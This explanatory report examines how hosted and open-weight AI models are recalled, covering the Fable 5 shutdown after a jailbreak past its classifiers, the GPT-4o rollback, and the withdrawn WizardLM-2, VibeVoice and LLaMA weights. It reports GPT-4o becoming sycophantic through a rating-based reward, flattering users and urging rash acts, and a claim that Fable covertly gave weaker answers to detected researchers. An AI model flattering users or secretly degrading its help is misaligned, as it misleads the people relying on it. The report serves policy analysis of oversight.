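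But testing can't find every fault, and an expensive recall also gives a maker a reason to deny a fault or delay fixing it. NHTSA closed the remote-driving investigation because incidents had been few and minor, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect. For faults of that kind, six quick updates are surely better than one workshop visit, because a third of owners never bring their cars in.

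The reply is weaker where the first failure can kill someone. The reply also assumes that the maker tells the regulator what it is fixing. Tesla had released two other Autopilot updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to address high-speed collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why it had left them out. An update outside a recall may protect drivers just as well, but it doesn't come with the defect report, letters to owners or quarterly counts that let outsiders check it. Makers should fix more faults when repair is easy, but easy repair is a poor reason to test less, particularly when the maker decides which fixes to call a recall.

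## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o: switching off or rolling back a hosted model

A hosted AI model is easier to change than a Tesla because users have no copy to update, so the company doesn't have to find them or ask them to do anything. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic cut off its most powerful models for every customer within five hours of a government order. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of the model behind ChatGPT.

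### How one change reaches every user

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends the text to a data centre. Software there checks the user's account and adds the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt. It then passes everything to one of many identical copies of the model and sends back the answer.

The developer can intervene anywhere along this route. It can reword the system prompt to change how the model behaves without retraining it. It can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can roll the model back by sending requests to an earlier version whose weights it has kept, or shut the model down by refusing all requests for it. The developer makes these changes on its own machines, so they take little more work for a million users than for ten.

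Anthropic also sells access through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so it needs the cloud companies' help to shut a model down completely. Asking a few business partners is still far easier than writing to two million car owners. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off "all users in all regions", according to a copy of Amazon's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

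All of this depends on the weights staying on those servers. If someone leaks them, the developer can still switch off its own copies, but other people can run theirs.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers to block requests that looked like hacking.

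On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

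In an order that came at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreign citizens working at Anthropic. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* in the Miami Herald.

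The order didn't cover Americans, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. That evening, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and, at 9:59, an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

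Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown fits the EU's definition of a recall, and it was a nearly perfect one because Fable customers had no way to decline.

### Acting before the facts were clear

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, of a kind that defenders look for every day. The company later tested eight other models on the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a flaw. All eight, including Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

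Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. On the public evidence, this jailbreak added little to what people could already do with other models, though the government may have known more than it disclosed.

Officials could stop access on a Friday before settling the question because they could restore it if they were wrong. Anthropic's engineers spent the following days reviewing the evidence with them. An investigation that begins after weights are published can inform later decisions, but it can't undo the release. However, the ability to reverse an order also makes it tempting to act on thin evidence, especially when someone else bears the consequences.

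The legal basis was uncertain too. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive them. The department could restrict those users only by treating access to the running model as an export.

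### How Fable 5 came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 he restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, though customers of the three cloud companies had to wait a little longer.

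Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, because looking for a flaw to fix resembles looking for one to exploit.

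The repair was therefore a filter in front of the model, and the skill that had worried the government remained in the model itself. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them. The hosted model meets the first three conditions for a recall almost completely, but it does not meet the fourth, which is that the remedy removes the hazard. Hosting lets the developer keep adding remedies as people find ways around the old ones.

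Hosting a model also lets the developer look for people who misuse it. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Some customers disliked this requirement, and an organisation that can't send its records to anyone else couldn't use the model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which reached all of ChatGPT by the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

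OpenAI traced the fault to how it had trained the update. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked useful, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

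OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and a small number of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on whether users liked the answers, and a flattering model does well on that measure. The training had the same weakness, so a model it had spoiled could easily pass the trial.

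After release, OpenAI monitored how people used the update and read their feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

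OpenAI had removed the update for all users about five days after the first ones got it. But the bad version had also spread quickly, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A fault that appears only in rare requests could last much longer on a hosted model, even if the developer can remove it quickly once somebody finds it.

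OpenAI could roll GPT-4o back to an earlier version that people already used and mostly liked, so ChatGPT kept working throughout. Anthropic didn't have that option in June 2026 and could offer Fable's customers only a less capable model.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its approval process for updates. It said problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad "personality" would be reasons to stop a launch, even when the metrics look good. It planned an earlier trial with volunteers for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations. It had released this update without much notice because it expected few people to see a difference.

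Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that OpenAI couldn't have rolled the update back if the model had been open source. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, most users would probably have switched to a corrected version, but anyone who enjoyed the flattery or had built a business on it could have kept the old one.

### What remains after a shutdown

Shutting down a model prevents new answers but does not retract the ones it has already given. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already made a rash decision that weekend with the model's encouragement. OpenAI's account of the episode does not mention any attempt to contact such people, and they would have been hard to identify.

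Programmers who used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 kept the code it had written, and their products went on running it. If a hosted model had been writing insecure code, switching it off would leave the flaws in every program that contained them. The developer would then face something much more like a car recall. If it still had records of requests, they would help it find and warn the affected customers.

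The same applies to an attacker who already has a working exploit. The news outlet Semafor reported that the US government suspected a China-linked group of having used the Fable jailbreak before the shutdown. It was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If the suspicion was right, the order stopped the group from getting more help from the model but did not take back what the group had learned.

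Companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and they could keep fixing those weaknesses without it. Any models that other developers had distilled from a hosted model before it went offline would also keep the abilities they had gained.

### The cost to people who rely on a model

Verizon objected to disabling Samsung's phones because some customers had no other phone. The same objection applied to Fable 5 on a far larger scale. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model before Anthropic switched it off. It had been public for three days, so few could have come to depend on it completely, but some businesses had already built it into their services. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable through the web-hosting company Netlify began to fail.

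Legion LegalTech, a US company with its software developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion had good reason to use strong terms because it was seeking an urgent court order, but a small company can permanently lose customers during an outage of two and a half weeks, so restoring access doesn't undo all the effects of a shutdown.

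Security teams had a different complaint about the ban, which did not affect attackers who used other models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

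Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, responded to the shutdown by saying that a nation that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The US government has the same worry about its own suppliers. A week before the shutdown, it issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that US troops depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

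Supporters of open weights see all this as an argument for models that nobody can switch off. In *Open platforms beat power plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) wrote that the episode was speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to secure "AI that no one else can terminate", and that he expected them to invest more in open source. He also objected to Anthropic's own use of its control. He wrote that the company at first secretly weakened Fable's answers for people it detected doing research on language models, and began telling them only after a backlash.

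That second complaint doesn't depend on any government order. A company can repair a hosted model without its users' help, but it can also make the model worse without their knowledge. *Fable's return and fallout* says some users reported that Fable 5 performed worse after it returned, but they didn't have the weights to compare it with the earlier version. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it. This stability matters to a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment, or to a hospital that has spent months testing one version and doesn't want to start again.

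Melious' *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* argues for open weights, which the company sells access to on European servers. Melious acknowledges that its models are "not the frontier" and couldn't have replaced Fable 5 for customers who needed its full ability. Melious could also cut off its own customers, but unlike Fable 5's customers, they could take the same model to another host or run it themselves.

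The same protection extends to criminals, whose copies of the weights cannot be switched off either. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the classifiers, as Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) points out, so the repair that brought Fable 5 back would not have restricted anyone running a public copy.

Users can get much of the protection without every model being public. A business that keeps an open-weight model in reserve can keep working, though less well, if it loses its hosted one. The reserve model only has to be good enough for the business's own work. Translating documents or summarising records may not require anything close to the most capable model. The problem is harder for the security teams that wanted Mythos for its rare skill at finding flaws, because a public model with that skill would also be available to the attackers they are defending against.

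Better rules for using the switch would help them more. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to turn leading models on and off. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and fair. Such a law could require officials to give reasons and let hospitals or defenders keep access while the company makes repairs, much as Lutnick did for selected organisations after two weeks. It could not guarantee customers much notice in an emergency, because a warning would also give attackers time to use the model before it went offline.

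## WizardLM-2, VibeVoice and LLaMA: attempts to take back public weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every copy ran on servers it or its partners controlled. Other developers have tried to withdraw models after the public had the weights. Microsoft deleted the language model WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it in April 2024. In September 2025 it withdrew the larger version of its speech model VibeVoice, along with the code for running it, eleven days after the first release. Meta planned to give the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them in March 2023. In the summer of 2026 anyone could still download all three models from pages their makers did not run.

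### WizardLM-2: a missed safety test

A team at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024. Its largest version was fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and the team said human judges rated it only slightly below a recent version of GPT-4.

Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve a model before anyone at the company publishes it. According to a report in The Information, quoted on Slashdot, the board tests whether a model can do harmful things such as producing violent or disturbing content. The WizardLM team skipped that step. In an April 16 apology quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test because it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. It said it was now completing the test quickly.

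By then other people had the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several of them had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. One was the Hugging Face user alpindale, whose *WizardLM-2-8x22B* files date from April 16, the day of the apology. OctoAI, a company that runs models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as it came out, and later published its own toxicity test.

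It is unclear whether Microsoft asked any platform to remove these copies, and the company declined to comment to 404 Media. Its case would have been weak because the team had released WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone irrevocable permission to copy and share the work. Microsoft might have argued that its researchers needed the board's approval to grant that permission, but people had relied on the public licence in good faith.

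More than two years later, in June 2026, the WizardLM team's Hugging Face account listed no public models. But alpindale's copy was still up in late July, and its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so the number of people is probably smaller. Featherless' *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024), a page from another commercial host, still offered the model in May.

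Microsoft could no longer withdraw or fix the copies people had already downloaded, whatever the toxicity test eventually found. The missed test doesn't show that WizardLM-2 was dangerous, and the model may have been no worse than many that stayed online.

### VibeVoice: withdrawal after misuse

VibeVoice-TTS turns a written script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. A user can supply a short recording of a real person, and the model imitates that voice. Microsoft published the model on August 25, 2025, and warned that people could misuse its realistic speech for impersonation, fraud or disinformation.

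On September 5 Microsoft removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the log in its *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft didn't describe the misuse in the log. It had ruled out several uses in the model's documentation, including cloning someone's voice without recorded consent and faking a voice live on a phone call.

Microsoft only partly withdrew VibeVoice. It took down the larger model's weights and the program that generates speech from the models, but left the smaller model's weights on Hugging Face, where *VibeVoice-1.5B* was still available in August 2026. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page that hosts copies of the whole family, describes the larger model as only "marginally better" in rhythm and in keeping each speaker's voice consistent. If that is right, Microsoft was still supplying most of the ability to anyone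 who could find the missing program.

The program was easy to find. Volunteers had copied it and kept developing it. According to a notice in brenth82's *ViPodspeak*, their version exists to preserve the code after the official version disappeared. It also includes unofficial tools for fine-tuning the model.

The larger model survived because a user called aoi-ot had uploaded a complete copy to Hugging Face on September 4, one day before Microsoft deleted the original. AEmotion Studio took its copy from there, as did a user called Vladiussion, whose *VibeVoice* page thanks aoi-ot and was up in August 2026. Someone else took the weights from ModelScope, a Chinese site where Microsoft had also posted them. Their page, *VibeVoice 7B*, argues that the model's MIT licence permits redistribution and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a complaint with Hugging Face. Several copies of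 the larger model were still online a year after the withdrawal, so Microsoft probably didn't pursue their removal.

People had also made the model easier to run. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* is a compressed version that was available in late August 2026. Its maker ran it on one high-end gaming graphics card and generated 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds.

### The disclaimer and the watermark

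Microsoft's documentation lists three protections against misuse. The model automatically adds a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every recording. It also adds an inaudible watermark that lets others check whether a recording came from VibeVoice. And Microsoft said it logged requests in scrambled form to look for patterns of abuse.

AEmotion Studio states that all three are "baked into the released weights" and that its copy preserves them, but it offers no test results. The claim can't be true of the logging, because a log needs a server to receive it and a person who runs the model at home sends no data to Microsoft.

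The other two protections, the spoken disclaimer and the watermark, might persist in an unaltered copy, but relying on them would be unwise. A user can delete the disclaimer step if the accompanying program adds it, or trim the disclaimer off with any audio editor if the model itself speaks it. The watermark is harder to remove because people can't hear where it is. Someone would have to test each altered version to find out whether the watermark survives compression or fine-tuning.

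Vladiussion's page also reproduces a promise from Microsoft's original documentation that, if the team hears of undesired behaviour, "we will update this repository with appropriate mitigations". Microsoft can't update that repository because it belongs to Vladiussion.

### LLaMA: a leak from a restricted release

Meta began offering LLaMA to researchers on February 24, 2023. It came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The two largest were among the best language models of the time. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. Applicants from universities, government agencies and charities had to agree to a non-commercial licence, and Meta approved them case by case.

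Meta therefore started with a list of everyone who held a copy, which Microsoft never had. The list was accurate for about a week, until someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan on Friday, March 3, and the files spread quickly. According to CyberScoop, one user proposed on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the torrent link. All four model sizes together came to about 235 gigabytes, which a server with a good connection could download in under two hours.

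Programmers soon made it practical for ordinary people to run the leaked model. On March 10 the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop by storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. Others got it working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though very slowly.

Academics also built on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version into Alpaca, a model that followed instructions. A group led by Berkeley made a chatbot called Vicuna and, to respect Meta's licence, at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. These were useless without the original weights, but anyone who had the leaked files could add the two together and get a working chatbot.

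On June 6, 2023, members of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the danger of LLaMA being used for fraud, malware and harassment (US Senate, 2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model and how it was changing its practices given the model's "unrestrained availability". The following month, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

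### Takedown notices

Meta tried to remove the leaked copies from websites, mainly by sending takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US copyright law. A copyright owner can send a notice to a website without a judge first reviewing the claim. In it, the owner identifies the material and declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The website can avoid liability for what its users posted if it removes the material promptly.

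The person who posted the material can object with a counter-notice. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has sued, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. The poster must give a real name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US court, which could deter a hobbyist in a dispute with Meta.

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, concerned llama-dl, a GitHub repository (a project's folder of files) that offered a fast download of the LLaMA weights. GitHub users can make their own copies of a repository, called forks. Meta's agent had reviewed a "representative number" of llama-dl's forks and believed that all or most of them infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

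One letter thus dealt with 403 repositories, which is far more efficient than a car recall that has to trace owners one at a time. But it did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded. Two weeks later, between April 4 and 7, a user called huggyllama put the 65-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. The page, huggyllama's *llama-65b*, was still up in 2026. According to the page, people should use the model only if Meta has approved them and they have lost their copy or had trouble converting it, but nothing on the page checks whether they qualify.

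Some uploaders now maintain the old files. One found that modern programs had trouble reading the original format and converted the weights to a newer one, published as *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF*, which was online in September 2026. The uploader asks people to report any copyright violation and offers to remove the material. Meta presumably has little reason to request removal, because it has released much better models for free.

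### Whether copyright covers weights

A takedown notice depends on the sender owning a copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that US law probably doesn't give model weights copyright protection in most cases. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover a procedure or a method of operation, whatever form it takes.

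The best argument that copyright protects weights is an analogy with ordinary software. People can't read the ones and zeros of a program as the computer runs it, yet copying them is infringement, and someone who copies a model also takes the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros are a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. Some judges might not find this distinction decisive, and the question remains unsettled.

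Notices like Meta's have a sound basis if courts accept the analogy with software. Otherwise, a developer has to rely on its contracts, which bind only the people who agreed to them. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Meta could in principle have sued the researcher who leaked LLaMA, if it had known who that was, but it had no agreement with the thousands of people who then downloaded the torrent.

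The same weakness affects the licences on models that developers publish deliberately. Anyone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence normally loses permission to use the copyrighted work, but if there is no copyright, people don't need that permission. Henderson and Lemley also point out that researchers regularly repost models under different licences, so a later user may never see the original terms.

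They see some benefit in this, because restrictive terms can discourage honest safety research and protect large companies from competitors. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses than let each developer write its own rules. But a developer that wants its weights back is left with a tool that works mainly because platforms remove material before anyone tests the claim.

### The Claude Code leak

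Anthropic used the same tool on a larger scale in 2026, though it had lost source code, not weights. Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models write and edit software on a user's computer. On March 31 the company accidentally included a debugging file in a routine Claude Code update. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error and said no sensitive customer data had leaked. Fortune (2026) noted that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025.

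Copies appeared across GitHub within hours. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes how Anthropic's takedown request temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate forks of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours the company narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. Mistakes on this scale are possible because a single notice can cover a whole network of forks. In 2025 GitHub received 2,661 notices, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

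Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in another programming language. This version, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April. It is unclear whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright, or whether Anthropic holds full copyright in the original, since Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source code.

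The leak was embarrassing and useful to competitors, but Anthropic kept control of its models, which matter most. Claude Code sends requests to them on Anthropic's servers, and the leaked files did not include them. Someone with the code could study how the program works or connect it to a different model, but couldn't run Claude without Anthropic's permission. If the weights had leaked instead, Anthropic would have been in Meta's position in 2023, with a far more capable model.

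### The arithmetic of surviving copies

Suppose that 1,000 people hold copies of a model and that a very successful campaign deletes each copy with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. On average 10 copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

That is roughly one chance in 23,000. The outcome depends heavily on how many copies there were at the start:

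| Copies at the start | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

If there are 1,000 copies, even a 50% chance of eliminating them all requires a 99.93% chance of deleting each one. No recall described so far comes close to that rate for items in people's homes.

One surviving copy can restore the supply. If everyone who has the file passes it to one new person a day, a single copy becomes 1,024 in ten days. In a car recall, by contrast, the unrepaired cars don't multiply, so repairing 990 of 1,000 equally dangerous cars removes 99% of the danger.

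Real copies are not independent. If all 1,000 were on one website, its operator could remove them all with a single decision. A developer's best chance is therefore in the first minutes or hours, while there are few copies in few places. Microsoft acted within hours on WizardLM-2 and was still too late. The 99% figure is also far too high for files on private disks, which only their owners can see. News of a withdrawal also prompts people to save copies they would not otherwise have kept.

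The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it counts any surviving copy as a full failure. A file forgotten on an old laptop harms nobody. A copy restores the supply only if its owner shares it, as happened with all three models.

### What withdrawal still achieves

Taking down the official copy still deters casual misusers. A teenager who wants to fake a classmate's voice may follow the first link in a search, find a dead page and give up. Each easily found copy that disappears helps a little against this kind of misuse.

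Unofficial copies are also riskier to use, which deters careful people. After the Claude Code leak, the security company Trend Micro described criminals using fake copies of the code to spread malware. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger likewise has to trust that it is what the uploader claims.

When a maker withdraws a model, it also stops fixing faults and answering questions, so a business that needs a supplier it can hold responsible will probably choose another model. But the maker also loses its best way to reach users. People who still want the larger VibeVoice now get updates from volunteers, who aim to keep the model available and have made it easier to modify.

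A withdrawal can also serve as a public warning if the maker explains it. The WizardLM team did this fairly well by naming the test it had missed, which let OctoAI run its own. Microsoft's note on VibeVoice was much less useful because it mentioned only use contrary to the "stated intent". A bank that identifies customers by voice would have wanted to know whether people were using the model to get past its checks.

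Companies that run a withdrawn model for customers are the easiest holders of its weights to reach, because they can be identified and located and have reputations to protect. A developer can ask them to stop, and a government may be able to order them to. Even so, Featherless was still offering WizardLM-2 two years after Microsoft deleted it.

Even when withdrawal fails, the risk from a released language model can fall as the model ages. Unlike Takata's inflators, which grow more dangerous as they get older, an old language model adds less and less to what people can do with newer ones. Few people who want help with a fraud in 2026 would choose the original LLaMA. This is less true of VibeVoice, because a cloned voice only has to be good enough to fool someone on the phone, and a model that could do that in 2025 can still do it.

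## Modified copies on Hugging Face: whether a repair can follow them

A mirror of WizardLM-2 contains the same weights that Microsoft deleted, so anyone who finds it can identify it. A modified copy is harder to recognise, especially if its maker has renamed it, and other people may have built further models from it. If the original developer discovers a fault, a repair has to reach the modified copies and the models built from them as well.

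Repairs are hard to track across millions of models, but licence notices are easier. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a restriction on a model's use stays visible as people build one model from another.

### A count of two million repositories

The public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, collected in October 2025, yielded 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression or some other method. The links were extracted from tags, descriptions and file names.

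Some developers publish their models under licences that forbid uses such as surveillance, malware or military work. Xu and colleagues found 1,916 models with such restrictions and no parent model. Within ten steps of these they found 133,812 descendants, about 70 for each original. They then used a program to check whether each descendant's public licence information still showed a restriction. The program searched the licence text for prohibitions and named harms, and was right about 95% of the time on a test set of 200 licences.

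The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. The formula is the one for radioactive decay, with steps in place of years:

Share that keeps the evidence = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

About 20% of models three steps down still show the restriction (0.5^(3/1.31) ≈ 0.20), and about 7% do after five steps. The curve fits the data closely. Descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all lost most of the evidence of the restriction, though at different speeds.

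An auditor can sometimes tell that a restriction has been dropped, for example when a model has a permissive licence and its parent has a restrictive one. Xu and colleagues also counted the models that had enough public evidence for an auditor to reach a finding. After one step, 38% had enough. The share was above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Most of the models without enough evidence had no usable licence information. Some had a licence but descended from a model without one, or from parents whose terms conflicted.

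Merging models adds a little to the problem. When the parent models' licences differed, the merged model had a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictive licences. The models' ages may explain part of that difference.

### Why software packages do better

Xu and colleagues compared these results with the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of software that programmers build into their own programs. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived works to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depended on them, from 1 for terms as strict as the GPL to 0 for fully permissive ones. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth.

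They attribute the difference to how people build each product. A program lists the packages it needs in a file that other software can read, so the links stay visible even along a long chain. A fine-tuned model contains its parent's altered weights, and nobody can read the parent's name or licence from them. The comparison isn't like for like, because one side measures how strict a licence is and the other whether any restriction is visible. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it matters for repairs too. A program usually fetches its packages by name during installation, so a corrected package can reach users the next time they install the program, unless the programmer has specified an older version. A fine-tuned model fetches nothing from its parent, so a correction to the parent can't reach it this way.

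A platform could demand better labelling. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which unlabelled models take on their ancestors' terms. It made no difference when the platform applied it to fewer than half of those models, and many had no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked better. At present, the auditable share drops below 20% at the seventh step. When the declaration rule was applied to 75% of unlabelled models, the share didn't drop that low until about the twentieth step on average, though results varied widely between runs. But the simulation assumes that a model with no clear ancestor is restricted.

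The audit covers published licence information on one site at one date. Xu and colleagues did not test the models' behaviour or look for misuse, and a restriction may still be legally binding after every public trace of it is gone. The results are only indirect evidence about repairs. Many uploaders leave out the licence notice even though it takes only a line of text, and passing on a repair takes far more work. But people have more reason to want a repair than a restriction.

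### Why a corrected version stays where it is

A corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products share a few base models, so one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in many places at once. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

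People who have altered the model have more to do. Someone who only compressed it can run the compression again on the new version. Someone who fine-tuned it has to repeat the training, which requires the original data, computing power and continued interest in a project they may have finished a year ago. Someone who merged several models needs a corrected version of each faulty one.

Many people also share adapters, small sets of extra weights that a user loads alongside the original model. The user can easily swap in the corrected original, but the adapter's maker trained it to fit the old weights, so it may work less well with the new ones.

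The repair reaches a smaller share of each generation of derivatives, because nobody can rebuild from a corrected parent until the parent's maker has produced one. If 80% of makers rebuild once they have a corrected parent, the repair reaches 80% of the first generation, 64% of the second and 51% of the third.

The original developer also can't assume that a derivative has the same faults as its parent. Tse and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, so somebody has to test each derivative separately.

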